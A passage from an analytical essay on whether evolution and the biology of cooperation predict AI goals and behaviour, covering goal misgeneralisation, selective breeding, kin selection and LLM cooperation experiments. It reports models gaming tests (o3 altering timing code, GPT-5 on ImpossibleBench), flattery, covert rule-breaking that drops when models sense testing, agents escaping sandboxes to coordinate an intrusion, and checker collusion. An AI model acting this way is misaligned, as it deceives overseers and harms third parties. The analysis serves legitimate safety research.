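The weak conclusion no longer depends on evidence from evolution, because researchers have produced the same kind of gap in networks. This gap, called goal misgeneralisation, occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character still ran skilfully to the end and often went past the coin. In another game, a network earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and in training there were more chests than keys. When they made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the network collected many more keys than it could use.

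A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose it predicts the reward from two signals, one from a coin and one from an end wall. The coin is small and gives a signal of 1, while the wall is large and gives a signal of 3. In training, they always appear together, with a reward of 10. The unit's weights on both signals start at 0.

- Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so the weights end at 1 for the coin and 3 for the wall.
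- The prediction is now perfect: 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10.
- If the two appear separately, the unit values the wall alone at 9 and the coin alone at 1.

The reward was correct throughout, but training put most of the weight on the wall because the wall was easier to detect. Developers can fix this by adding examples in which a coin alone earns 10 and a wall alone earns nothing. Only weights of 10 for the coin and 0 for the wall then fit all the examples, and gradient descent will approach them. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in the game, where placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

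Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported a different case in the same year, in which a network learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with an agent that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the network followed that agent and collected penalties.

These experiments establish the weak conclusion for small networks. They also show that a few well-chosen examples can close the gap if developers know what to separate. The strong conclusion therefore depends on whether the human case is evidence about how large the gap will be in capable networks and how hard it will be to find.

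### What genes can set

Pope objects that natural selection could not shape human values directly, because genes build only the reward circuits and learning rules through which people acquire those values. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this severely limits what genes can make a person want. The nerves that carry sweet taste signals from the tongue follow much the same path in everyone, so genes can connect them to reward. Which neurons come to represent "my descendants" depends on what each person has learned, so genes have no fixed set of neurons to connect to reward. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they had no desire for it that selection could have strengthened.

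In this account, people learn to want ice cream because they eat it and their reward circuits respond. Pope adds that ancient and modern people are like separate training runs of the same design. Someone who grew up with ice cream learned their tastes in the modern world, whereas the CoinRun network had finished training before anyone moved the coin. This is a good point about ice cream but a weaker one about contraception. American regulators approved the pill in 1960, and within about five years millions of women were using it. Most of them had grown up without it, so their existing desires guided how they used a new option, much as the argument says.

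Evolution could shape people's brains only indirectly, through the genome, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. These are two of the causes that kept people from wanting fitness, and both are absent in language models. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour, and the model has already learned concepts of kindness and honesty from text before post-training begins. We therefore can't infer from the human case that a network's goals will end up as far from its developers' intentions as human goals are from fitness.

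Defenders of the argument reply that people did have ideas close to fitness, such as having many grandchildren or a powerful family. Selection could have made these desires dominate, but comfort, curiosity and status often outweigh them. Pope answers that rewards for such long-term results would be too rare and too late for a brain to learn much from them, since nobody knows how many grandchildren they will have until decades after the choices that affected the number.

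A stronger reply is that gradient descent has no separate store of goals to adjust either. It changes whatever weights lower the error. A model that can represent kindness can also represent what a human rater will approve of. If both lead to the same answers in training, gradient descent may strengthen either one, just as it trained the agent to head for the wall rather than the coin. This supports the weak conclusion, but it does not restore the inference from the size of the gap between human goals and genetic fitness.

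Pope's objection, if it is right, leaves open what goals machines will have. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* notes that he claims only that human history is not evidence for any side, including his own.

### Was fitness the target?

Some critics think it is a mistake to treat fitness as a fixed target that selection favoured, like the correct labels in a set of photographs. Suppose a breeder likes light-coloured moths and lets eight in ten light ones breed but only four in ten dark ones. If each breeding moth leaves ten offspring, light moths have an average fitness of 8 and dark moths of 4. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness values only measure how strongly. In nature, which trait is favoured can also change. Dark peppered moths became common in English industrial areas when soot darkened the trees, and light ones recovered when the air got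 cleaner.

These critics say that selection favoured many particular traits in people, including wanting sex, wanting children, protecting them and seeking status. Most people still have all of these traits. On this view, a developer who always rewards the same thing might expect a network that reliably pursues it.

The usual reply is that moths of whichever colour the birds overlooked always left more offspring. Similarly, when a program learns Go by playing against copies of itself, the moves that win change as its opponents improve, but it is always rewarded for winning. I think this reply is enough for games, but it fits language models less well, because companies reward them for many things at once, such as correct code, polite refusals and answers that users like, and often revise the mixture. That makes their post-training more like human evolution, with its many partly conflicting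 drives, than like training a program to classify photographs.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also points out that the word "gene" is confusing because it can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity. Selection acts on the unit of heredity, so an animal that carried extra copies of its DNA in every cell would not be any fitter. This weakens a thought experiment by Yudkowsky and Soares in *A lot of people want kids*, another part of the book's supplement. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and prevents every illness, and they expect that parents would gladly accept it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* similarly asks whether parents would protest if their children moved to silicon.

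Parents who agreed would show that they don't value DNA for its own sake. But if the new machinery passed the family's traits on to grandchildren, it would do the job that genes do now, so accepting it would not clearly be a failure to pursue fitness. Contraception is a better example of that failure because it reduces the number of children.

### Selective breeding

Developers choose the situations in which a network trains, examine the results and change the training if they dislike them. Natural selection does none of this, so several critics prefer to compare training with selective breeding.

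Their favourite example is dogs, but an experiment on foxes shows selective breeding more clearly. In 1959 Dmitri Belyaev's group in Siberia began breeding silver foxes, choosing the parents only for tameness. After 30 to 35 generations, most of the pups were eager for human contact. The group also reported floppy ears and patchy coats, traits it had not selected for, although later researchers found that some of these were already present in farmed foxes. The breeders got the behaviour they wanted, possibly with side effects.

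Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the related claim that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich draw on domestication to argue that people who decide which systems to keep can favour docility instead, even in a competitive market. They agree with Hendrycks that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

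The comparison with breeding is also a partial reply to the argument from sweetness. Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, points out that evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream, because our ancestors had none to eat. But developers can invent new situations, see what a model does in them and train it to do better, as with the extra levels in CoinRun.

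This works only if the developers can see the fault. A fox doesn't know why a breeder selects it, but a language model can often recognise a test from the text it receives. *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* imagines a god who tries to make people care about their genetic fitness. If the god let only people who claimed to care about it reproduce, anyone who knew the rule could say so while wanting something else.

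In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found evidence that correction can be powerful but has limits. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to apply written principles against deceiving people. In their tests, the rate at which it secretly broke rules fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made secret rule-breaking less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, a problem with no precedent in natural selection or fox breeding.

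### Eight billion people

Another objection is that humans have been very successful in terms of genetic fitness. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased the number of copies of human genes. If intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find traces of some that died out, such as ruined cities built by dinosaurs or elephants.

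Yudkowsky and Soares reply that hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible. Sperm banks pay donors, although a man who wanted to maximise his fitness would pay to donate. Few tyrants used their power to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling.

Population size is poor evidence for either side, because selection depends on which individuals leave more copies of their genes than others, and a gene can spread while a population shrinks. It is also unsafe to extrapolate from falling birth rates, because any genes that made people want more children would become more common over the generations. If the average instead stayed at 1.4 children per woman, where about 2.1 would keep the population steady, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the last, and after ten generations the population would be less than 2 per cent of its original size.

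It is more useful to ask which human desires survived new technology. Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal found in 2022 that about 22 per cent of adults in Michigan had no children and did not want any, so most adults there had children, wanted them or had not ruled them out. People also limited the size of their families long before the pill. In *The Anthropology of Childhood*, David Lancy describes foraging societies that used abortion and infanticide when they could not support another child. People seem to have always weighed having children against other things, which makes contraception less of a break with the past than people who make the argument suggest.

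Care for one's own children has proved especially durable. Selection acted on it often and directly, because babies whose parents neglected them usually died. Sweetness, by contrast, was only an indirect sign of nutrition, and it became an unreliable one once people could manufacture it. If the pattern carries over, a network's goals should be more reliable where training measures the intended result itself than where it measures a sign of that result.

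Yudkowsky and Soares fear that even a goal close to kindness would eventually fail. Contraception lets people satisfy their desire for sex without reproducing, and a very capable AI might similarly invent something that satisfies its learned goal while giving people nothing they would want. This is possible, but we can't tell from the comparison with evolution whether a learned goal of kindness would go wrong like the taste for sugar or keep working like parental care.

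### Innate drives and a lifetime of learning

Steven Byrnes thinks the evolutionary comparison is unnecessary, because human learning provides a closer one. The brain has innate drives, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which reward some experiences and punish others. These drives shape a person's adult goals. The counterpart in a machine is the reward function, the rule that scores behaviour during reinforcement learning.

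He imagines a designer who worked 100,000 years ago and wanted people to leave many descendants. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm, makes injuries hurt, and makes sweet food rewarding when they are hungry. She tests her design on the African savannah, adjusts it until people do well there, and then leaves them alone. Today she would find many things she hadn't planned:

- People care deeply about things that her drives did not specify, such as a particular tattoo or the position of Jupiter.
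- They change the drives themselves, with drugs that reduce hunger or improve attention.
- They satisfy old drives in new ways, for example by exploring the imaginary world of a video game instead of their surroundings.

Each item is a reason to worry about machines that learn from rewards, and none depends on genes. The designer has difficulty because the drives she builds respond to things she could specify in advance, while people learn and invent far beyond those. A developer may be able to write code that counts the tasks a robot finishes, but not code that measures whether the robot's owner is better off.

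The comparison also gives some reason for hope. People born blind never receive the innate rewards that come from seeing faces, yet they do not seem to care less about others, so human values may not depend on an exact set of innate drives. People also do not simply seek reward, since most avoid cocaine even though they know it would be intensely pleasurable. Turner used this kind of example in 2022 to argue that training a system with reward need not make it want reward.

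How much of this applies depends on the kind of training. Pre-training on text has no counterpart to innate drives. The rewards used for reinforcement learning in post-training are closer, but developers can change them between runs, whereas nobody can change which tastes a newborn finds pleasant. Developers can also train another model on human judgements to score qualities that are hard to write into code. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that, unlike most current language models, learn continually and act on their own for long periods. The comparison will become stronger if developers build such systems.

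### What recent models pursue

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. According to OpenAI, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other rewards that had limited flattery. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a chatbot's flattery to a squirrel's urge to bury nuts. But this failure differed from the one in CoinRun because the reward itself favoured the unwanted behaviour, so developers could fix it by changing the reward.

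Coding models have shown something closer to the CoinRun failure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked to make a program faster, o3 altered the code that measured the time. When METR asked whether the user intended this, the model consistently answered no, so it had the right concept of the user's intent but did not act on it.

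Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues separated the two possible goals with ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written description. A model could pass only by violating the description, and in one version GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Stricter instructions greatly reduced the cheating on some tasks, which suggests that the models did not have a fixed goal of passing tests whatever the user wanted.

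These results extend the weak conclusion to large language models. They give less support to the claim that the learned goals will be alien, because passing a test and pleasing a user are easy to recognise as by-products of what developers rewarded. But a familiar goal can still be harmful, and a powerful system whose only goal was to pass tests could do great damage in pursuing it. Narrow training can also sometimes cause much broader misbehaviour, for reasons related to the characters a model has learned from text.

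In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an AI pessimist and an AI optimist, the optimist objects that developers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that this record should count for more than a comparison with evolution, because it comes from trained networks themselves. However, it is a record of behaviour, mostly in situations similar to those in training, and the pessimist's fear is about systems with options that no present system has.

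The strong conclusion also assumes that a system will pursue its mistaken goal steadily. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues tested a related idea by repeating tasks many times and separating the errors that recurred from those that varied between attempts. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal should make mostly recurring errors. Instead, the longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of errors that varied. This is evidence against steady pursuit in the models they tested. However, inconsistent systems can also cause serious accidents, and developers are trying to make models more consistent over long tasks.

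Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still expect disaster, because they think the decisive change will come when a system is capable enough to stop people from correcting it. Developers could then no longer fix a newly discovered fault by adding examples, as they could in CoinRun. That is a serious reason for caution, but it depends on what such a system could do and how well developers can check its goals beforehand, and people's use of contraception is not evidence about either.

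## Do the reasons organisms evolved to cooperate apply to machines?

People return lost wallets and help strangers they will never see again. Biologists have worked out several conditions under which natural selection produces helpers, even though the helper gives something up. Some writers on AI use these conditions to predict whether machines will cooperate with each other or with people.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) starts with the simplest case, in which a cooperator gives up an amount *c* so that someone else gains *b*, and a defector gives up nothing. Both amounts are measured in units of reproduction, which can be genetic or cultural. Suppose a group of 11 has six cooperators, *b* is 3, *c* is 1, and each cooperator helps one other member chosen at random. A cooperator gains 3 × 5/10 − 1 = 0.5 on average, and a defector gains 3 × 6/10 = 1.8. Defectors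 leave more offspring, so cooperators eventually disappear, even though each member would gain 2 if all 11 cooperated and nothing if all 11 defected.

Cooperation can survive if enough of the help goes to other cooperators. Nowak gives five ways this can happen:

| Route | Selection can favour helping if | With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | relatedness *r* > *c*/*b* | *r* is above 1/3 |
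| Direct reciprocity | chance of meeting again *w* > *c*/*b* | *w* is above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | chance of knowing the other's reputation *q* > *c*/*b* | *q* is above 1/3 |
| Networks | *b*/*c* > average number of neighbours *k* | *k* is below 3 |
| Groups | *b*/*c* > 1 + (maximum group size *n* / number of groups *m*) | *n* is less than twice *m* |

### Relatives

The first condition is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, which also has the form *r* × *b* > *c*. When a gene makes its carrier help a relative, it loses *c* copies through the carrier and gains, on average, *r* × *b* copies through the relative. Full brothers have a relatedness (*r*) of 1/2, so helping a brother in the example gains 1.5 copies and loses 1, and the gene spreads. Cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so helping a cousin gains only 0.375 copies for the same loss, and the gene dies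 out. J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the gain equals the loss of his own life.

Relatedness is the chance that two individuals share a particular gene through recent common descent, not their overall genetic similarity. All people share most of their DNA, but helping others cannot make a gene more common if everyone already has it.

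Cells in one body have a relatedness of almost 1, and most of them leave no lasting descendants. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a similar case in certain bacteria that live in chains, where roughly every tenth cell dies to supply the others with nitrogen. The cells it feeds carry its genes and keep dividing.

### Copies of one model

Kin selection changes which genes spread because relatives who receive help go on to reproduce. It can apply to AI systems only if their own behaviour affects which systems people copy. Two running copies of a language model have identical weights, but even if this is treated as a relatedness of 1, it isn't enough to predict that they will help each other whenever the benefit to the recipient exceeds the harm to the helper.

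Suppose a company runs 100 copies of each of two models, and every copy normally finishes ten jobs a month. Copies of the first model also help other copies that are stuck. Each gives up one job to do this, and its help lets another copy finish three more. The effect depends on whom they help and how the company chooses what to run:

- If they help only each other, they finish 12 jobs each, while copies of the second model finish 10. A company that divides up next month's copies in proportion to finished jobs will give the first model about 55 per cent, so helping spreads.
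- If they help any copy at random, half the benefit goes to the second model. They then finish 10.5 jobs each and the others finish 11.5, so the first model's share falls to about 48 per cent.
- If the company keeps running 100 copies of each whatever happens, helping has no effect on the shares.

Developers choose between models mostly by their test results, cost and sales, which usually depend little on whether copies of a model help each other. This may change as companies give more work to teams of agents and copy the set-ups that perform best.

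Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically favor helping a copy the way natural selection can favor helping a relative. When a person saves a sister's life, the sister may pass on a gene for helping that they share, even if she never helps anyone herself. But if one copy of a model helps another and only the second earns a reward, training strengthens the second copy's actions and not the helper's. Developers can change this by giving the whole team one score, and copies trained that way may cooperate well. The cause would then be the shared score, since it could make two different models cooperate just as well.

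### Repeated meetings and reputations

Direct reciprocity can make it beneficial to help a stranger, or even a member of another species. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. It won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

After each round, the same two players meet again with probability *w*, so they play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. If cooperating gives the other player 3 and takes 1 from the cooperator, two tit-for-tat players gain 2 each per round. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. When *w* is 0.5, the players meet twice on average and tit-for-tat gains 4, which beats 3. When *w* is 0.2, they meet 1.25 times and it gains only 2.5. The two strategies break even when *w* is 1/3.

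That threshold only protects cooperation that is already common. Under Nowak's stricter condition, *w* must be above 0.6 in this example for a single tit-for-tat player to have a better-than-random chance of taking over a population of defectors. One accidental defection can also set off a long series of retaliations. A more generous version of tit-for-tat deals with this by forgiving a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, or two times in three here.

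In indirect reciprocity, the reward for helping comes from other people who have heard about the help. This works even when two people meet only once, but somebody has to observe what happened and tell others.

To reciprocate, an AI system needs a memory of past dealings, a way to recognise the other party and a good chance of meeting it again. Few chatbots have all three. A long conversation contains many exchanges, but a chatbot that stores no notes has no record of them in the next conversation. An AI customer-service agent deals with most customers only once. Agents that work on the same software project for months, or trade under fixed accounts on one marketplace, come much closer to meeting these conditions, especially if they can search a log of earlier dealings. A marketplace that publishes ratings also makes indirect reciprocity possible.

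Identity is the least reliable of the three. An operator can replace the model behind an account overnight, and an agent with a bad record may be able to open a new account for free. But if customers judge every copy of a model by how one copy behaves, the developer has a strong reason to prevent cheating.

These conditions make cooperation beneficial, but some process still has to produce the cooperative behaviour. In animals, that process is selection or learning. For AI agents, an operator could shut down those that others avoid, or training could reward long-term results. An agent that can plan might also cooperate because it expects retaliation if it doesn't, and then stop when it knows that a meeting is the last.

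### Neighbours and teams

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) derived the network condition. In its model, each individual interacts only with its neighbours, and when one dies, the neighbours compete to fill its place. Cooperators can therefore form clusters in which they mostly help each other. If helping a neighbour gives it a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1 to the helper, cooperation succeeds on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four.

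Many AI agents work in chains, each passing its results to the next, so they have few neighbours. In evolution, having few neighbours can favour cooperation because it lets clusters of cooperators grow outwards. But operators usually install a new version of an AI agent everywhere at once, which prevents clusters from growing this way.

*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) gives the condition for groups. Defectors do better than cooperators within any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split in two more often, and each split eliminates another group. Cooperation wins more easily when groups are small and numerous. *b*/*c* has to exceed 1.5 with 20 groups of up to 10 members each, and 6 with 10 groups of up to 50.

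A company that runs many small teams of agents, copies the best teams and deletes the worst would fit this description fairly well, but it might get results it doesn't want. In the 1970s Michael Wade bred groups of flour beetles from whichever groups had the smallest populations. The groups became smaller, partly because the beetles ate more of each other's eggs and young. Selection between teams similarly favors whatever raises a team's score, including sabotage of other teams.

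### The case that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks thinks competition between companies and between armies will select for AI systems that deceive people and seek power. He imagines one company telling its agents never to break the law and another telling them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes outperform the first's, and other companies will copy them. Less scrupulous developers can also overtake those who build systems that care about people. Software generations could also be far shorter than human ones.

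He concludes that the routes to cooperation could make this worse rather than prevent it. People can reciprocate with AI systems only as long as people have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and he expects much more capable AI systems to treat people similarly while reciprocating among themselves. He also expects kin selection to make AI systems favour their own kind, since people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. AI-only groups would outcompete mixed groups unless people added something useful.

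The point about reciprocity holds if people can return only a small benefit, because *b* then no longer exceeds *c*. At present, people provide AI systems with large benefits, namely electricity, chips and permission to run, but Hendrycks is concerned with systems that could obtain these without us.

The argument from kinship is weaker. Hendrycks makes a slip in stating Hamilton's rule backwards, requiring the cost-benefit ratio to exceed relatedness. More seriously, he treats relatedness as general similarity. Two systems from rival companies both run on silicon, but helping each other would spread a tendency to help only if both had that tendency and the help led people to make more copies of it.

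### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and differential reproduction). These conditions cover selection by people, as in dog breeding, as well as selection by the environment, as in a harsh winter. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with this broad definition but bases his conclusion on a narrower one, blind selection, which does tend to produce selfish animals.

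They judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are so far fully domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. If systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would become feral, and Hendrycks's argument would apply.

Boudry and Friederich don't take domesticated to mean safe. An army could select AI weapons for lethality and keep full control of their reproduction. They argue that market competition often rewards safety, and point to aviation, where airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer. But airline passengers hear about crashes and are themselves at risk from them. A customer may never find out that an AI agent is dishonest, or may benefit from its dishonesty towards someone else. Control over copying is therefore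 a better reason to expect AI systems to please their buyers than to expect them to treat everyone well.

A system that understood its breeders' criteria might also hide the traits they select against. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception could not explain how selection made it selfish. But selection can favour harmful traits without any scheming, because breeders can select only for what they can measure. Eicher's *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) shows this with a simulation. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value to the world, and models with higher test scores leave more copies. When scores were unrelated to true value, about a quarter of beliefs would be expected to be deceptive at the start, meaning that they scored well but did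 harm. After selection, about 35 per cent were. When scores matched true value perfectly, none were. The simulation contains no real language models and does not measure how good actual tests are.

Biologists have recently taken up the same distinction. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without their direction. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, reports that the three want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". They also point out that an AI system could pass on what it has learned and improve its own design without waiting for useful mutations. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomes their approach but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest.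 They disagree mainly about how long people will keep control, which biology can't settle.

### Whether human kindness was an accident

Some people hope that any intelligent system will discover the value of kindness, because kindness was useful to our ancestors. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares replies that there are many ways to get the benefits of cooperation without being kind. For example, an agent could work out, case by case, when helping serves its own goals. In his view, people came to care about others because of particular features of their brains and surroundings, and a mind that developed differently would probably end up with different motives.

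Research on generosity supports part of this. Tit-for-tat doesn't explain why people tip waiters in cities they will never visit again. In 2011 Andrew Delton and colleagues simulated agents that could not be certain whether they would meet a partner again. Selection made the agents generous even when they were unlikely to meet again, because an agent loses more by losing a lasting partner than by helping one stranger. An agent with better information about future meetings would need less of this generosity. Soares also thinks empathy depends on quirks of human brains, perhaps because we understand other people's feelings with some of the same machinery that produces our own.

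One good reply is that language models can acquire kindness in a way our ancestors couldn't. They learn from an enormous amount of writing by and about people who care for each other, and developers then reward considerate answers, even when the model gains nothing else by them. A different cause may produce the same result, as with the aeroplane's thrust. But the evidence that a model is kind then has to come from its training and behaviour, where kindness can be hard to distinguish from a goal of pleasing people.

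Calculation takes time and computing power for machines too. Gradient descent may find a simple habit of helping more easily than a way to predict accurately when each act of help will benefit the system. Soares expects a sufficiently capable system to notice such habits and revise them. People can do this too, and many who have reflected on their sympathies have extended them to foreigners and animals, but they already cared about others when they started to reflect.

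Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argues that a powerful AI might need to care about people only very slightly to leave them alive, because doing so would take only a tiny part of its resources. Soares doubts that slight care would be directed at what people actually want. Soares's essay is persuasive against the idea that intelligence automatically brings kindness, but much less persuasive as a prediction about systems trained on human writing and judgements.

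### A lineage that hedges its bets

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to study how selection acts when an agent's task conflicts with a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to complete its task by sending a document to someone who may have no right to see it.

The model follows a lineage, a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, all the copies face the same choice between a task action and a conduct action, and the environment then rewards one of the two. Every copy that took the rewarded action produces the same number of new copies, and the rest produce none. Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80 per cent of generations and the conduct action in 20 per cent. A single copy has the best chance of a reward if it always takes the task action. But if every copy does so, the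 lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards the conduct action.

The table follows 100 copies through ten generations, eight of which reward the task and two conduct. Each rewarded copy produces two.

| Share of copies taking the task action | Chance that a given copy earns the reward | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 68% | 687 |
| 90% | 74% | 441 |
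| 99% | 79.4% | 9 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The 68 per cent is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2. The lineage grows fastest with an 80/20 split because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. If *p* is the frequency with which the environment rewards the task and *f* is the share of copies that take the task action, the long-run growth rate depends on:

*p* × log *f* + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *f*)

This is largest when *f* equals *p*. Some desert plants hedge in a similar way by keeping part of their seed dormant each year, so a single drought can't destroy all of it.

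A copy that takes the conduct action has a 20 per cent chance of reproducing when it could have had an 80 per cent chance, but its lineage benefits. This resembles an organism's sacrifice for its relatives, and both depend on behaviour determining who gets copied. However, the copies in the model never meet or help each other.

The exact 80/20 result needs strong assumptions. The reward frequencies must stay constant, each generation must be independent of the last, and the agents must not influence what the environment rewards. The population must also be so large that chance doesn't alter the shares. Most importantly, all copies must face the same outcome, and those that choose wrongly must leave no copies. If each copy faced a separate outcome, always taking the task action would be best. If all copies shared an outcome in only half of the generations, the best share for the task action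 would be 88%.

The model's result is also not a recommendation that AI systems break rules four times in five. In situations where people never reward the task action, the fastest-growing lineage never takes it. A sandbox, or test environment, that rewards only finished tasks selects for copies that always finish the task. Brennan and colleagues also model an agent that counts how often each action earned a reward. After 100 experiences in which conduct earned the reward, the agent needs about 100 in the sandbox to reverse its usual choice, but it will probably commit its first violation within 12.

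Nobody has shown that this kind of selection shaped deployed models. In Brennan and colleagues' experiments, small networks came close to the 80/20 type of split when they were trained to predict which action would earn the reward, with all their past experience replayed. Networks trained by reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions tended instead towards always choosing the action that earned rewards more often. Reinforcement learning in the post-training of language models is closer to the second method. The model of selection also leaves out agents that deceive their evaluators and gives agents no option to ask for guidance. Even a lineage perfectly adapted to its environment would follow only what that environment rewards, which may not be what people ought to reward.

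### Cooperation against outsiders

Machines that cooperate with each other may not help people, and can harm them. Brennan and colleagues recount that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks, each in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents found that they could all reach one internal software registry, used it as a message board, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Investigators also found that some agents refused or held back, and that some helped others with no benefit to themselves.

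The agents had a shared channel and a record of past messages, which are part of what reciprocity requires. But nobody has established how the agents acquired their behaviour. Calling it kin selection would require evidence that helping other agents had affected which models OpenAI kept, and the account contains none.

The difference between the two kinds of cooperation matters when a developer uses one AI system to check another. The developer wants both to cooperate with people, but does not want the checker to do favours for the system it is checking. Nowak's conditions suggest that developers can discourage such favours by clearing the checker's memory between jobs, hiding which agent produced the work, and not pairing the same two systems repeatedly, all of which lower *w* and *q*. These steps will not help if the checker overlooks faults for another reason, such as being a copy of the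 same model and making the same mistakes. Using a different model and rewarding it for each real fault it finds would address that more directly.

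## Do language-model agents cooperate as evolutionary theory predicts?

Evolutionary theory predicts that agents will help more when help is worth more, when partners return it, and when they will meet again or can learn each other's reputations. Researchers have begun to test this by having language models play the games that biologists and economists use to study cooperation. The results are hard to interpret because the models were trained on textbooks and articles about these same games. A model that plays tit-for-tat may be responding to the payoffs or reproducing a well-known answer. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it changes the game so that the well-known answer is wrong.

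### Ten generations of a donor game

In an early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve copies of one model played a donor game, in which agents can give to partners they will never meet again. Each copy started with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, the copies met in random pairs, and one member of each pair could give up some of its units so that the other received twice that amount. The giver could see how much its partner had given in the previous round, and how generous the recipient of that gift had been before that.

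Recipients get twice what the donor gives up, so indirect reciprocity can favour giving if agents know a partner's reputation more than half the time. Here, agents had some information about their partner's reputation in every round except the first, so in theory cooperation could spread.

After each generation, the six richest agents stayed and six new ones replaced the rest. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote its own modified strategy. For each of three models, Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth rose over the generations. With GPT-4o it fell slightly in all five runs, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose in several runs and then collapsed.

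Whether cooperation took hold among Claude agents depended on how a run began. In the three runs where it did, the first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its units, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two where it did not. A threshold between these figures would make sense if reciprocity benefits agents only once it is fairly common, but five runs are too few to establish one.

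When givers could see only the partner's last gift, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini, which suggests that the agents used reputations. The overall pattern did not change when recipients received 1.5 or 3 times what the giver gave up, instead of twice as much. This is a weak test because giving benefits the group at all three multipliers. A stronger test would use a multiplier below 1, to see whether the agents keep giving when every gift reduces the group's total wealth.

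The strategies also became more complicated, but complexity is poor evidence of adaptation. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation included a bonus for the last 14 per cent of rounds, which could never take effect because the agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

A larger problem is that the new agents rewrote the strategies they inherited. Suppose agents give away 50 per cent on average in the first generation, and a random half of them survive each generation. If every new agent writes a strategy 4 percentage points more generous than the ones it inherited, the average rises by 2 points per generation and reaches 68 per cent in the tenth, without any selection for generosity. The form of Price's equation used earlier omits this bias because it assumes that offspring resemble their parents on average. The full equation has a second term for it.

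Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents less generous. More generous agents also survived more often in the best Claude run than in the best GPT-4o run, so selection may have contributed too. But its effect can't be measured separately from that of the new agents' generosity with this design.

### A market with a neutral control

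One way to measure the bias is to run the same experiment without selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues did this with an arithmetic task in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936) for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

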